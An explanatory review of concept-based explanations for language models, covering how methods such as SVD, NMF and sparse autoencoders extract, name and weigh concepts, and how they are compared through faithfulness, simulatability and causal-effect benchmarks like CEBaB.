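# Concept-based explanations of language models and how to compare them fairly

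## What concept-based explanations are and what a comparison must measure

A concept-based explanation describes what a language model does in terms of ideas people already use, such as "dentistry" or "food quality", instead of single words or the numbers inside the network. Researchers want such explanations because people who rely on a model's output, or who have to find its mistakes, need some account of how the model produces that output, and nobody can get this from reading a modern model's code. Many methods now produce concept-based explanations, but they often disagree about the same model, so researchers have also had to work out how to tell which explanation is better and in what respect.

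A classifier can guess a person's profession from a short biography. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and removed the first sentence of each, which names the occupation, so that a model has to infer it from the rest. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study that compares explanation methods, includes one of these biographies. The biography contains the sentence "He is especially interested in dental procedures", and the classifier answers "dentist".

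One way to explain that answer is to highlight words using a word attribution, a list of scores with one for each word or word piece in the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main ways to compute these scores. Some methods delete, mask or replace a word and measure how much the output changes. Others use gradients, the rate at which the output changes as the numbers that represent the word change. For the biography above, a sensible attribution would presumably put much of its weight on "dental".

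The concept explanation in *ConSim* has two parts. The first is a concept whose most strongly activating words are "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth". The second is a concept whose words are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Both carry a plus sign, which here means between 5 and 30 per cent of the total weight, and both carry it for the class "dentist" in general as well as for this one text. If the explanation is right, the classifier treats Indian names and places as evidence for dentistry. Few readers would have guessed that, and highlighted words in a single biography would not have shown that it is a general habit of the model. (The cause may be nothing deeper than which dentists have biographies online.)

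In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) distinguish attributions, which show "where" a model looks, from concept explanations, which show "what" it comprehends. An attribution also explains only one text at a time, and, as Sun points out, scoring each word separately misses cases in which two words matter only together. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) say that attributions usually link the raw input to the output, while concept explanations link an abstraction of the input to the output.

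Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), whose software library *Interpreto* offers both kinds of explanation, give a hypothetical example of how the difference might matter in practice. A developer is debugging a model that recognises emotions. The highlighted words look plausible, but some predictions are wrong. The concept weights then suggest that the model separates "fear" from "sadness" badly, and a further check finds that two data sources number the classes differently. The example is not an experiment, so it does not establish that concepts are better for debugging. Concept-based explanations also add several steps between the model and the reader, any of which can go wrong.

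### The model in two parts

A language model computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that a layer produces for a given text are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. To look for concepts, one cuts the explained model *f* at some layer into two functions:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here *x* is the text, *h* is the part of the model up to the cut, and *g* is the part after it. The first part produces a list of *p* activations, a = h(x), and *g* turns that list into the output, which in the example is one score per profession. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) set out this notation for image models in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, and *ConSim* applies it to text with the cut at the second-to-last layer. A late cut shows which ideas the model has available just before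 it produces the output, but little about how it arrived at them.

Most methods treat a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. For example, if a layer has only two neurons and a biography gives the activations (2, 1), the biography's value on the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Another text with activations (1, −2) has the value 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −1.0. If biographies of dentists have high values on this direction and other biographies do not, the direction may represent a concept of dentistry. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

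A method that finds *k* such concepts translates the *p* activations into *k* concept values, u = t(a), which make up the concept space. Most methods can also translate the concept values back into activations, at least approximately. Passing these rebuilt activations through *g* shows what the model would have output using only the concepts.

### Finding, describing and weighing concepts

Building an explanation of this type takes three stages. The first finds the concepts by constructing the translation *t*. The second describes them, because a reader can't interpret a direction from its list of numbers. The description may be the top words, as in the dentistry example, or a label written by a person or a language model. The third weighs the concepts by estimating how far each one pushes the output towards a class, either for one text (a local explanation) or for the class as a whole (a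 global one).

Researchers divide concept-based explanation into different steps. Fel and colleagues describe two, extracting concepts and estimating their importance, and illustrate the concepts with image crops. *ConSim* treats describing the concepts as a separate component, and *Interpreto* adds a first step, splitting the model. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023), an early method for text, finds concepts in a classifier's last layer and estimates the importance of each.

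A comparison can vary one stage or all three. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) vary only the first, extraction. They used several extraction methods to explain how one biography classifier chooses among dentist, physician and surgeon, and described every concept by its top words. With a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active concepts at a time, the leading concept for "dentist" has the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and counts in favour. With singular value decomposition (SVD), an older technique from linear algebra, the leading concept is "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", and it counts against. The same academic concept counts in favour of "physician", and for "surgeon" SVD yields no concept important enough to display. Both results could be correct, since academic vocabulary may well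 lower the score for "dentist". But a reader would learn different things from the two explanations, and that difference must come from the extraction method because nothing else changed.

If the researchers had also given one method top words and the other polished labels, a better score could have come from the labels. That may not matter to someone choosing a finished tool, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to improve a method, because a bad score might mean wrong concepts, poor descriptions of good concepts, or wrong weights. Calderon and Reichart similarly distinguish between extracting an insight about a model and communicating it, and they observe that most work on language models concerns extraction. A test that examines only the concept space does not measure how well a method communicates its insights.

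### Two different questions

Some methods start from a named concept and estimate how much it affects the model's output. One example in *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is estimating how far a CV-screening model's assessment moves if the candidate's race changes while the background factors behind the text stay fixed. This quantity is a causal concept effect, defined as the model's output on the changed text minus its output on the original. Such a method takes a concept and returns one number, or one number per class.

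Other methods start without a list of concepts and search for the ones the model has learned by itself. One such search found the concept of Indian names and places without anyone having to think of it first.

In *Position*, a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the distinction as one between concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs, and argue that it explains why results with autoencoders have been contradictory. One large evaluation they review used 113 yes-or-no tasks on known concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's concept values did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the autoencoder only approximates the activations and so loses information. But a classifier trained for one known concept cannot identify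 which concepts predict clicks on a headline, whereas the autoencoder supplies a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues are arguing for sparse autoencoders, and they acknowledge that results on known concepts have been improving. The record is therefore not a clean split between failure on known concepts and success on unknown ones, but their reason for separating the two kinds of task does not depend on such a split.

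We should not score all methods on one scale. To score a discovery method on the effect of a named concept, one must first decide which of its directions corresponds to that concept, so the score also depends on the quality of the match. There may be no match. In the *ConSim* example, none of the 15 concepts important enough to display for ten professions is recognisably about gender, but gender may still have an effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained several classifiers on such biographies and found that they tended to recognise women less reliably than men in occupations where women are the minority, even after the researchers had deleted first names and pronouns. A regulator who asks about gender needs a method that estimates the effect of gender. Such a method, however accurate, will not report that "delhi" counts towards dentistry unless someone asks about it. It would be unfair to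 penalise the method for missing concepts, because its user chooses which ones to test.

### Four yardsticks

Among methods that answer the same question, researchers use four main standards.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. The dentistry explanation is faithful if those two concepts really do raise the score for "dentist" by about as much as the weights indicate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, which may be worse than no explanation.

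Readability is how easily a person can understand what a concept stands for. One concept in the *ConSim* explanation is readable because its five words are all about teeth. Another concept in the same explanation, which has weight for "professor", has the top words "resolution", "perception", "globalization", "welcome" and "impaction", and it is hard to say what it stands for.

Complexity is how much a reader has to take in to understand the explanation. A common measure is the number of concepts that are active for a typical text. Other measures count all the concepts, or only those important enough to show.

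Simulatability is how well a person or language model, called the simulator, can predict the explained model's outputs on new inputs when given the explanations. The score is the share of new texts on which the simulator's guess equals f(x), even if f(x) is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a nurse for a physician, the right guess is "physician". *Interpreto* divides the task into predicting which concepts will be active from the text and predicting the model's answer from the active concepts. A good score therefore depends on all three stages, which makes the measure attractive for comparing whole explanations.

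These standards can conflict, as measurements by Fel and colleagues show. They compared several extraction methods on three image classifiers. Two of the methods were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows concepts only to add up and never to cancel. On ResNet50, one of the classifiers, PCA rebuilt the activations with a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for NMF. PCA was bound to do better, since a theorem guarantees that no other set of the same number of directions gives a smaller squared error. PCA is therefore slightly better on this common proxy for faithfulness. But it is clearly worse on complexity, because it used every concept for every image, while NMF left 44 per cent of the concept values at zero. PCA is probably also worse on readability, since Fel and colleagues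 judged NMF's concepts more interpretable, citing earlier studies with people.

### Why there is no answer key

Explanations of a real model are hard to compare because no correct explanation is available to check them against. Even with an open model, a researcher can inspect every activation and still not know how to translate them into human ideas. People cannot supply the correct explanation either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful, they would not need the explanation. They also warn against grading explanations against the correct answers to the task, because a model's errors need explaining as much as its successes, and human answers bring in views about how the model *ought* to reason.

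There is a mathematical side to the problem as well. Fel and colleagues write the search for concepts as an approximation A ≈ UVᵀ, where *A* holds the activations for many inputs, *V* the concept directions and *U* the concept values. For any invertible matrix *R*, however,

UVᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ)

and the right-hand side is a different set of concepts with exactly the same reconstruction error. How well the concepts rebuild the activations therefore cannot settle which concepts are the model's own. Each method gets a definite result by adding a requirement, for instance that concepts be at right angles, or non-negative, or rarely active, and it is the researcher who chooses the requirement.

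We can't observe a model's reasons directly, so we have to test an explanation by its observable consequences. For named concepts, we can construct pairs of texts that differ in the concept and measure the change in output, as *LIBERTy* does. For discovered concepts, we can remove a concept from the activations and check whether the output changes. We can also ask a simulator to predict the model's answers from the explanation, then compare the predictions with the actual answers.

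An explanation that helps users may still not describe how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, although the highlights don't show how it reached its answers. Simulation is a stricter test because the simulator has to match the model's output, not just make good decisions. But a simulator who knows what dentists do can often guess "dentist" from the biography alone, so the score means little until one subtracts the no-explanation baseline, which is the same simulator's score on the same texts without explanations.

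## How the methods find, name and weigh concepts

Reconstruction error alone cannot determine a unique set of concepts, so each extraction method adds a constraint. The common methods differ mainly in that constraint. Fel and colleagues write four of them as the same factorisation, A ≈ UVᵀ, under different constraints. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this framework to concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers whose designers build in named concepts from the start.

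### Six ways to translate activations

In the table below, *a* is the row vector of activations for one text, *u* is the row vector of concept values, and μ is the average of the activations over all texts. The table's first five rows follow *ConSim*, and the last follows *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Activations to concepts | Concepts to activations | Constraint |
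|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons-as-concepts | u = a | a = u | none |
| SVD | u = aV | a ≈ uVᵀ | directions at right angles |
| PCA | u = (a − μ)V | a ≈ uVᵀ + μ | the same, after subtracting the average |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | u = (a − μ)W | a ≈ uW⁺ + μ | concept values statistically independent |
| NMF | the u ≥ 0 that minimises ‖a − uVᵀ‖² | a ≈ uVᵀ | no negative numbers anywhere |
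| Sparse autoencoder | u = σ(aE + b) | a ≈ uD + c | few concepts active at once |

Neurons-as-concepts is the baseline. It loses no information because it uses the neurons unchanged, but it is useful only if single neurons already stand for recognisable ideas. Le Bail and colleagues take the common view that neurons often respond to several unrelated things. That view is now in dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

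SVD and PCA are close relatives. Both look for directions at right angles to each other that capture as much of the activations as possible, but PCA subtracts the average first and so describes only how texts differ from it. ICA asks for more than a lack of correlation: knowing a text's value on one concept should give no information about its value on another. (W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *W*, the nearest thing to an inverse when *W* is not square.)

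Unlike these methods, NMF has no encoding formula and works only on non-negative activations. To encode a new text, one keeps the directions fixed and solves a small optimisation problem for that text. The activations must be non-negative because NMF reconstructs them as sums of products of non-negative numbers, which can't be negative.

### Three texts, two sets of concepts

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to dental vocabulary and one to legal vocabulary. A dentist's biography produces the activations (2, 0), a lawyer's biography produces (0, 2), and the biography of a dentist who testifies in court produces (1, 1). We set each method to find two concepts.

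NMF returns the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Apart from rescaling or reordering them, this is the only solution, because no other pair of non-negative directions can combine without subtraction into both (2, 0) and (0, 2).

SVD returns (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2 to give it length one. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which has 5 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Their eigenvalues are 6 and 4.

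| Text | Activations | NMF values (dental, legal) | SVD values (shared, contrast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Lawyer | (0, 2) | 0, 2 | 1.41, −1.41 |
| Dentist in court | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

Both sets rebuild the activations exactly, so reconstruction error can't separate them, but a person trying to name the concepts easily could. The NMF concepts are "dental" and "legal". The shared SVD direction is harder to name because its value is 1.41 for all three texts, so the texts that activate it most give no clue to its meaning. A fair name would be roughly "amount of dental or legal vocabulary". The contrast direction has high values for dental texts and low ones for legal texts, so its name has to cover both ends. Its zero is also ambiguous, because the text about the dentist in court gets zero for having both vocabularies and a text about a gardener,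 with activations (0, 0), gets zero for having neither.

On the same texts, PCA first subtracts the average, μ = (1, 1), which leaves (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). Only the contrast between the texts remains, because the part they share is in μ. Fel and colleagues warn that in image models, PCA may not treat a dog's head as important if it appears in every picture of the class "dog", because it doesn't vary.

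SVD is also fragile here. If we drop the third text, both eigenvalues become 4, and any two directions at right angles work equally well. NMF still returns the axes. Fel and colleagues measured a similar instability on three image classifiers by extracting concepts from different subsets of the images and comparing the directions. PCA's instability scores were between 0.38 and 0.43, and NMF's were between 0.14 and 0.17, where lower is better.

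The example favors NMF, however, because two of its texts lie exactly on the axes. If the only texts had the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), NMF could return either the axes or those two mixed directions, and both would fit perfectly. The pair that is easier to name is also not always the more faithful one, because a classifier that has to tell dentists from lawyers may well compute something like the contrast.

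### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its encoder and decoder by gradient descent. Unlike PCA and SVD, it can have more concepts than the layer has neurons. In the formulas, *E* and *D* are matrices of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and σ is a function that switches most concepts off. There are two main ways to keep the number of active concepts small.

The older one adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error, so that training minimises

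‖a − â‖² + λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + … + |uₖ|)

where â is the rebuilt activation. Every active concept costs something, and training drives the less useful ones to zero. *ConSim* uses λ = 0.001. The penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, since nobody knows in advance how many concepts a given λ will leave active. A TopK autoencoder sets the number directly: it keeps the *k* largest concept values for each input and replaces the rest with zero. Le Bail and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that TopK gives better reconstruction for the same sparsity and leaves fewer dead concepts, meaning concepts that no longer activate for any input.

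The three texts show how sparsity affects the concepts. Suppose the autoencoder can use a third direction, (1, 1)/√2, alongside the two axes, and all directions have length one. With the axes alone, the text about the dentist in court has concept values 1 and 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. With the third direction, it has a single value of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 1 needs the third direction to reconstruct (1, 1), because neither axis can do so alone. Both versions therefore tend to give a frequent combination its own concept, in this case "dentists who testify". This concept is more specific than any that NMF found, but the reader now has three concepts to learn, and the concept values no longer show that this text has anything in common with the one about the other dentist.

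Autoencoders also take more care to train. Those in *ConSim* trained for up to 100,000 steps, and the researchers describe their procedure for reviving dead concepts as very sensitive to its settings. For the other extraction methods, they used a standard library, scikit-learn, with default parameters. A poor score for an autoencoder may therefore reflect its tuning.

### NMF on text classifiers

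Jourdan and colleagues brought NMF from image models to text with COCKATIEL. They used it to explain versions of the language model RoBERTa that they had trained to classify film and beer reviews. To make the activations non-negative, they added a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to the model's classifier. For each of the two classes, they then collected texts or sentences that the model assigned to that class and ran NMF on the activations.

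The researchers used the beer reviews to compare the method's concepts with human annotations. The classifier learned only to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5, but in 994 reviews people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. For each aspect, the researchers picked the concept, out of 20, that best located those passages. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47, against 40.9 for ConRAT, the best of the earlier methods they compared. The gain came from higher recall (58.4 against 39.7), while precision was slightly lower (40.6 against 43.8). They chose each concept on the same reviews they used for scoring, which inflates the scores. They also point out that a concept can match the passages on taste without affecting the classifier's decision.

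With the inserted ReLU, NMF explains a modified model. *ConSim* adds a ReLU to DistilBERT and T5 and trains them further to make "positive" versions. It has no NMF results for the unmodified versions or for Llama-3-8B. A researcher who wants to include NMF in a comparison must therefore either use only altered models or accept missing results. Semi-NMF avoids this problem by requiring only the concept values to be non-negative, so the activations and concept directions can contain negative numbers. Concepts can still only be added together, but a direction can now lower some neurons' activations, which makes it a little less like a simple part.

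### Starting from a named concept

All these methods leave the user to discover what the concepts are. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went the other way with TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. The user supplies examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random examples. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, *v*, becomes the concept. (Other methods for named concepts rewrite the text, match it with similar texts, or erase the concept from the activations.)

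To test whether the concept matters for a class, TCAV computes how the class score changes when the activations move slightly along *v*:

S(x) = ∇g(a) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's examples for which S(x) is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. The size of each effect doesn't matter, so a concept that raises the class score slightly for every picture gets the maximum of 1. At the second-to-last layer, the class score is a linear function of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every input and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

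Any set of examples, even a random one, yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random sets, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test catches meaningless directions, but it can't show that a direction represents the concept it is named after. When they trained a direction on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes. The direction presumably represented suits, which appear in the pictures of CEOs but aren't what makes someone a CEO.

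The methods find directions differently, but the results have much the same form. Li and colleagues treat every concept as a "virtual neuron", a function that turns activations into one number. For TCAV, the function is a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset, and a sparse autoencoder uses the same kind of sum but sets negative results to zero.

### Do the concepts cover enough?

A method might find ten readable, relevant concepts and still miss most of what the model uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the completeness score to detect this. They train a small extra network to turn the concept values back into activations, feed the result into the rest of the explained model, and compute

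completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the explained model − chance)

On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy. If chance is 50 per cent, predictions from the concepts alone must have been about 89 per cent accurate.

The completeness score has several weaknesses. It measures both accuracies against the correct answer, so concepts get no credit for reproducing the model's mistakes. Le Bail and colleagues avoid this by counting how often the model's prediction stays the same after the replacement. The extra network, which has 500 hidden units, can also extract information that no reader could, so completeness measures what the concepts contain and has little bearing on whether anyone can understand them. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that training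 this network also takes time. Yeh and colleagues trained their concepts to be complete, so a high score for those concepts is less surprising.

To divide the credit among concepts they use ConceptSHAP, an application of the Shapley value from game theory. For *m* concepts and a completeness function η, concept *i* receives

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* of the other concepts. In words, one adds the concepts one by one in every possible order and averages how much concept *i* improves completeness when it arrives. Take a model that answers "yes" if exactly one of two independent concepts is present, each with probability one half. Either concept alone is worthless, because it leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, and both together have completeness 1. Each concept gains 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each receives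 0.5. A method that examined concepts singly would have discarded both. The price is computation, since 20 concepts already have more than a million subsets.

The film reviews show that importance depends on how one defines it. The ConceptSHAP scores were 0.280 for a concept of direct condemnation ("worst", "awful", "waste") and 0.306 for a more indirect negative one ("not", "too", "even"). But when the researchers appended typical phrases to the test reviews, the condemning phrases lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, and the indirect ones only to 0.364. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the first one misses. (The four published scores add up to 0.90, although in theory they should add up to the completeness of 0.97, so they are probably estimates.)

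### Naming

The description that takes the least computation is a list of top words. *ConSim* runs each reasonably frequent word through the model by itself, computes its value on every concept, and shows the five words with the highest values for each concept, plus the five with the lowest if the concept can be negative. One pass over the vocabulary serves all concepts, so going from 20 concepts to 500 adds almost no computation. But each word is run without context, so a concept that responds to "not funny" but not to "funny" will probably get a misleading list.

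The second approach aligns concepts with a list of candidate labels. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to propose concepts that might matter for a task, with sentences illustrating each one. They then gave every discovered concept the label whose sentences activated it most on average. This requires using the language model only once per task instead of once per concept. But every concept gets a label, even when none fits, and the list contains only concepts that o1 proposed. It is therefore likely to miss a classifier's unexpected associations, such as counting Indian place names towards dentistry.

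The third approach has a language model write a new label from examples. Li and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to find texts that strongly activate the concept, mark the words where the activation is highest, and ask the model to summarize what they have in common. Given "Internet, computer, networks", the model might produce "terminologies related to computer networks". People can also write the labels. Jourdan and colleagues named their COCKATIEL concepts by hand, with results such as "boring/stupid movie", and acknowledge that another person might have chosen other names.

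These labels are easy to read, but each concept needs a separate request, which has room for only a few examples. The labels are also sensitive to the instructions. In an example from the *Interpreto* library, GPT-4.1-nano labels concepts from a small language model run on news articles. The first ten labels include "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". The extraction method may have found four nearly identical concepts, or four different ones that the labels fail to distinguish. The developers acknowledge that there is no good way to tell.

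### Weighing

A concept can be prominent in the activations without affecting the output. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in pictures of St Bernards. To estimate the effect, *ConSim* uses gradient times input:

φᵢ(u) = uᵢ × ∂y/∂uᵢ

Here *y* is the score for one class, computed from the rebuilt activations. The formula gives the local weight of concept *i* for one text by multiplying how strongly the concept is present by how fast *y* changes with it.

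In the example of the dentist in court, the activations are (1, 1). If the score for "dentist" is y = 1.0 × dental − 0.5 × legal, the total is 0.5. With the NMF concepts, the dental concept has weight 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 and the legal concept has weight 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. With the SVD concepts, the shared direction has weight 0.5 and the contrast has weight zero. Both explanations add up to the right total, but only the NMF explanation shows that legal vocabulary counts against "dentist".

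Global weights summarise the local ones over all the texts the model assigns to a class. Suppose the model assigns both dentists to "dentist" and we average their weights. The ordinary dentist's NMF weights are 2.0 for dental and 0 for legal, and averaging them with the other dentist's gives 1.5 and −0.25. *ConSim* divides these averages by the sum of their absolute values, here 1.75, which gives 0.86 and −0.14. It shows only concepts that reach 0.05 in absolute value for at least one class, and it replaces the numbers with signs. The dental concept gets a double plus because its weight is at least 0.3, and the legal concept gets a single minus. For SVD, the same steps give 0.4 for the shared direction and 0.6 for the contrast, so both get a double plus.

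Other weightings measure slightly different things. The gradient alone, which TCAV uses, would give the legal concept −0.5 even for the ordinary dentist, whose biography has no legal vocabulary. COCKATIEL uses total Sobol indices. It multiplies the concept values by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures the share of the resulting variation in the output due to each concept, including its interactions with others. For the dentist in court, the indices are 0.8 for dental and 0.2 for legal. They can capture interactions that a single gradient misses, but they are never negative, so a reader cannot tell from them that the legal concept lowers the output.

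Fel and colleagues proved that if the model is cut at the second-to-last layer, no way of weighting concepts does better than gradient times input on three tests. The first test removes concepts in order of importance and tracks the class score. The second adds them in that order to an empty representation and tracks the same score. The third removes random groups of concepts and correlates the change in score with the sum of their weights, and gradient times input gives a correlation of exactly 1. Integrated gradients, occlusion (removing one concept at a time) and RISE (averaging over random masks) do equally well on all three.

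The proof works because the model is linear after the second-to-last layer, so the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant. Each concept therefore contributes a fixed amount, uᵢ times its direction's effect on the score. Removing the concept lowers the score by that amount, and gradient times input computes the same quantity. If the model is split at an earlier layer, the contributions interact and the guarantee no longer holds.

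The guarantee also applies only to the weights for a given set of concepts, so the NMF and SVD weights in the example above are both optimal. It doesn't cover whatever the concepts fail to reconstruct. And "removing" a concept means setting its value to zero, which for PCA leaves an average amount of the concept instead of none. Still, a researcher who splits the model at this layer can compare extraction methods using the same simple weighting for all of them, without putting any at a disadvantage on these three tests.

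### One library for all the steps

Published methods usually differ in more than one step. COCKATIEL finds concepts separately for each class, weighs them with Sobol indices and uses hand-written names. *ConSim* uses one concept space for all classes, weighs concepts by gradient times input and generates their descriptions automatically. Scores from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

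*Interpreto*, a library presented in the demonstrations track of the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, puts the steps under one interface. The user chooses a model from the public repository Hugging Face and a layer at which to cut it, and the library collects the activations. The user then picks one of 15 ways to build the concept space, including neurons-as-concepts, PCA, SVD, ICA, NMF, Semi-NMF and several kinds of sparse autoencoder. The library can describe concepts with top words or other top examples, single vocabulary tokens, or labels from a language model. It computes weights with plain gradients or gradient times input, and offers seven measures for evaluating the result. Supervised methods such as TCAV are planned but not yet included, so for now the library can compare discovery methods only with each other.

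The short code for the news example splits the model Qwen3-0.6B, collects activations for 100 articles, fits 20 concepts with Semi-NMF and requests the labels. This takes under three minutes on an ordinary graphics card, while large autoencoders can take hours. In a second example, on classification, the library computes the weights before it requests labels, so the user pays to label only the concepts that matter.

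With shared code, a researcher can replace Semi-NMF with an autoencoder by changing one line and keep the same cut, texts, naming and weighting. Small details that papers often leave out also stay constant, such as whether the activations come from every word piece or only from the marker that summarises the whole text for a classifier. The developers check individual functions with automated tests and run the methods on hand-built models whose correct explanation is known.

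Running every method with identical code can still favour one of them. Twenty concepts may suit NMF but be far too few for an autoencoder. A labelling prompt written for all-positive concepts will work badly for SVD, because half of an SVD concept's meaning lies at its negative end.

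## Comparing against measured causal effects with CEBaB and LIBERTy

Running every method through the same code makes the results comparable but does not show which are correct. For named concepts, researchers can measure the causal concept effect on pairs of original and altered texts, then check how closely each method estimated that effect without seeing the altered text.

### The causal concept effect

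Suppose a classifier predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and we want to know how much food quality affects its predictions. Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so if we subtract the classifier's average prediction for reviews that complain about the food from its average for reviews that praise it, the difference will mix the effects of food and service.

The causal concept effect separates them. For a change in concept *C* from value *c* to value *c′*, the effect over a whole dataset is

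CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where *E* is an average over texts. The "do" means that someone sets the concept to a value, instead of picking out the texts that already have it. For one text *x*, the individual effect is

ICaCE(x) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

where *u* stands for the circumstances behind the text, such as the particular evening and the person writing. Because *f* returns a score for each class, an effect is a list with one number per class.

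Researchers can't rerun a restaurant visit with a different waiter, so they compare a pair of texts instead. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example. The original review is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Its counterfactual, the review the same customer would have written after better service, is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." Suppose the classifier predicts 3.6 stars for the original and 4.7 for the counterfactual. The reference effect of better service is then 1.1 stars, and a method that estimates 1.0 from the original alone is nearly right. The average over many such pairs estimates the effect for the dataset.

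The reference value measures a concept's effect on the classifier's predictions, not on human ratings. When editors changed the service in a review from bad to good, human ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, while the predictions of BERT, a small language model trained on the reviews, rose by 1.42. An explanation that put the effect of service on BERT's predictions at 0.98 would therefore be wrong, even though it matched the effect on human ratings.

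### CEBaB

CEBaB was the first large benchmark of this kind built from natural text. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to edit them. Each edit had one goal, such as making the review negative about the food or removing any opinion of it, while leaving everything else as it was. The four concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unknown. The dataset has 15,089 texts, including the edits. Five people then labelled every text for each concept and gave it an overall rating. The majority label matched the goal of the edit in 99 per cent of cases.

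The researchers tested six explanation methods on several classifiers. CONEXP is the naive difference between averages described above. S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the concept values, then changes one value. INLP erases a concept from the activations by repeatedly finding a direction that reveals it and removing that direction. CausaLM trains a second version of the language model that can't recognise the concept. The researchers adapted the other two methods, TCAV and ConceptSHAP, to return one vector per text.

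They also included a matching baseline called Approx, which uses an existing text as the counterfactual. To estimate the effect of better service on the lobster review, it randomly picks another customer's review with good food, good ambiance, good service and no mention of noise. It then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from the output for the matched review.

Three distances measure how far an estimate is from the reference. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Cosine distance compares only their directions, and norm difference compares only their lengths. The table shows the results for BERT, with the five possible star ratings as classes. Lower values are better.

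| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx (matching) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random vectors | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Four of the six methods did no better than Approx on any of the three distances. S-Learner beat it on L2, and INLP narrowly beat it on L2 and cosine. TCAV had the same cosine distance as random vectors.

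The comparison in the table is uneven because the methods were given different information. Approx and S-Learner got the direction of the concept change and predicted labels for all four concepts, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP got neither. This could explain much of TCAV's poor result. TCAV returns the same sensitivity to "food" whether the food gets better or worse, although the two changes have roughly opposite effects. If its vector points the right way for one change, it points the wrong way for the other, and the average cosine distance comes out near 1. A method can still do well on direction without the extra information, as INLP did.

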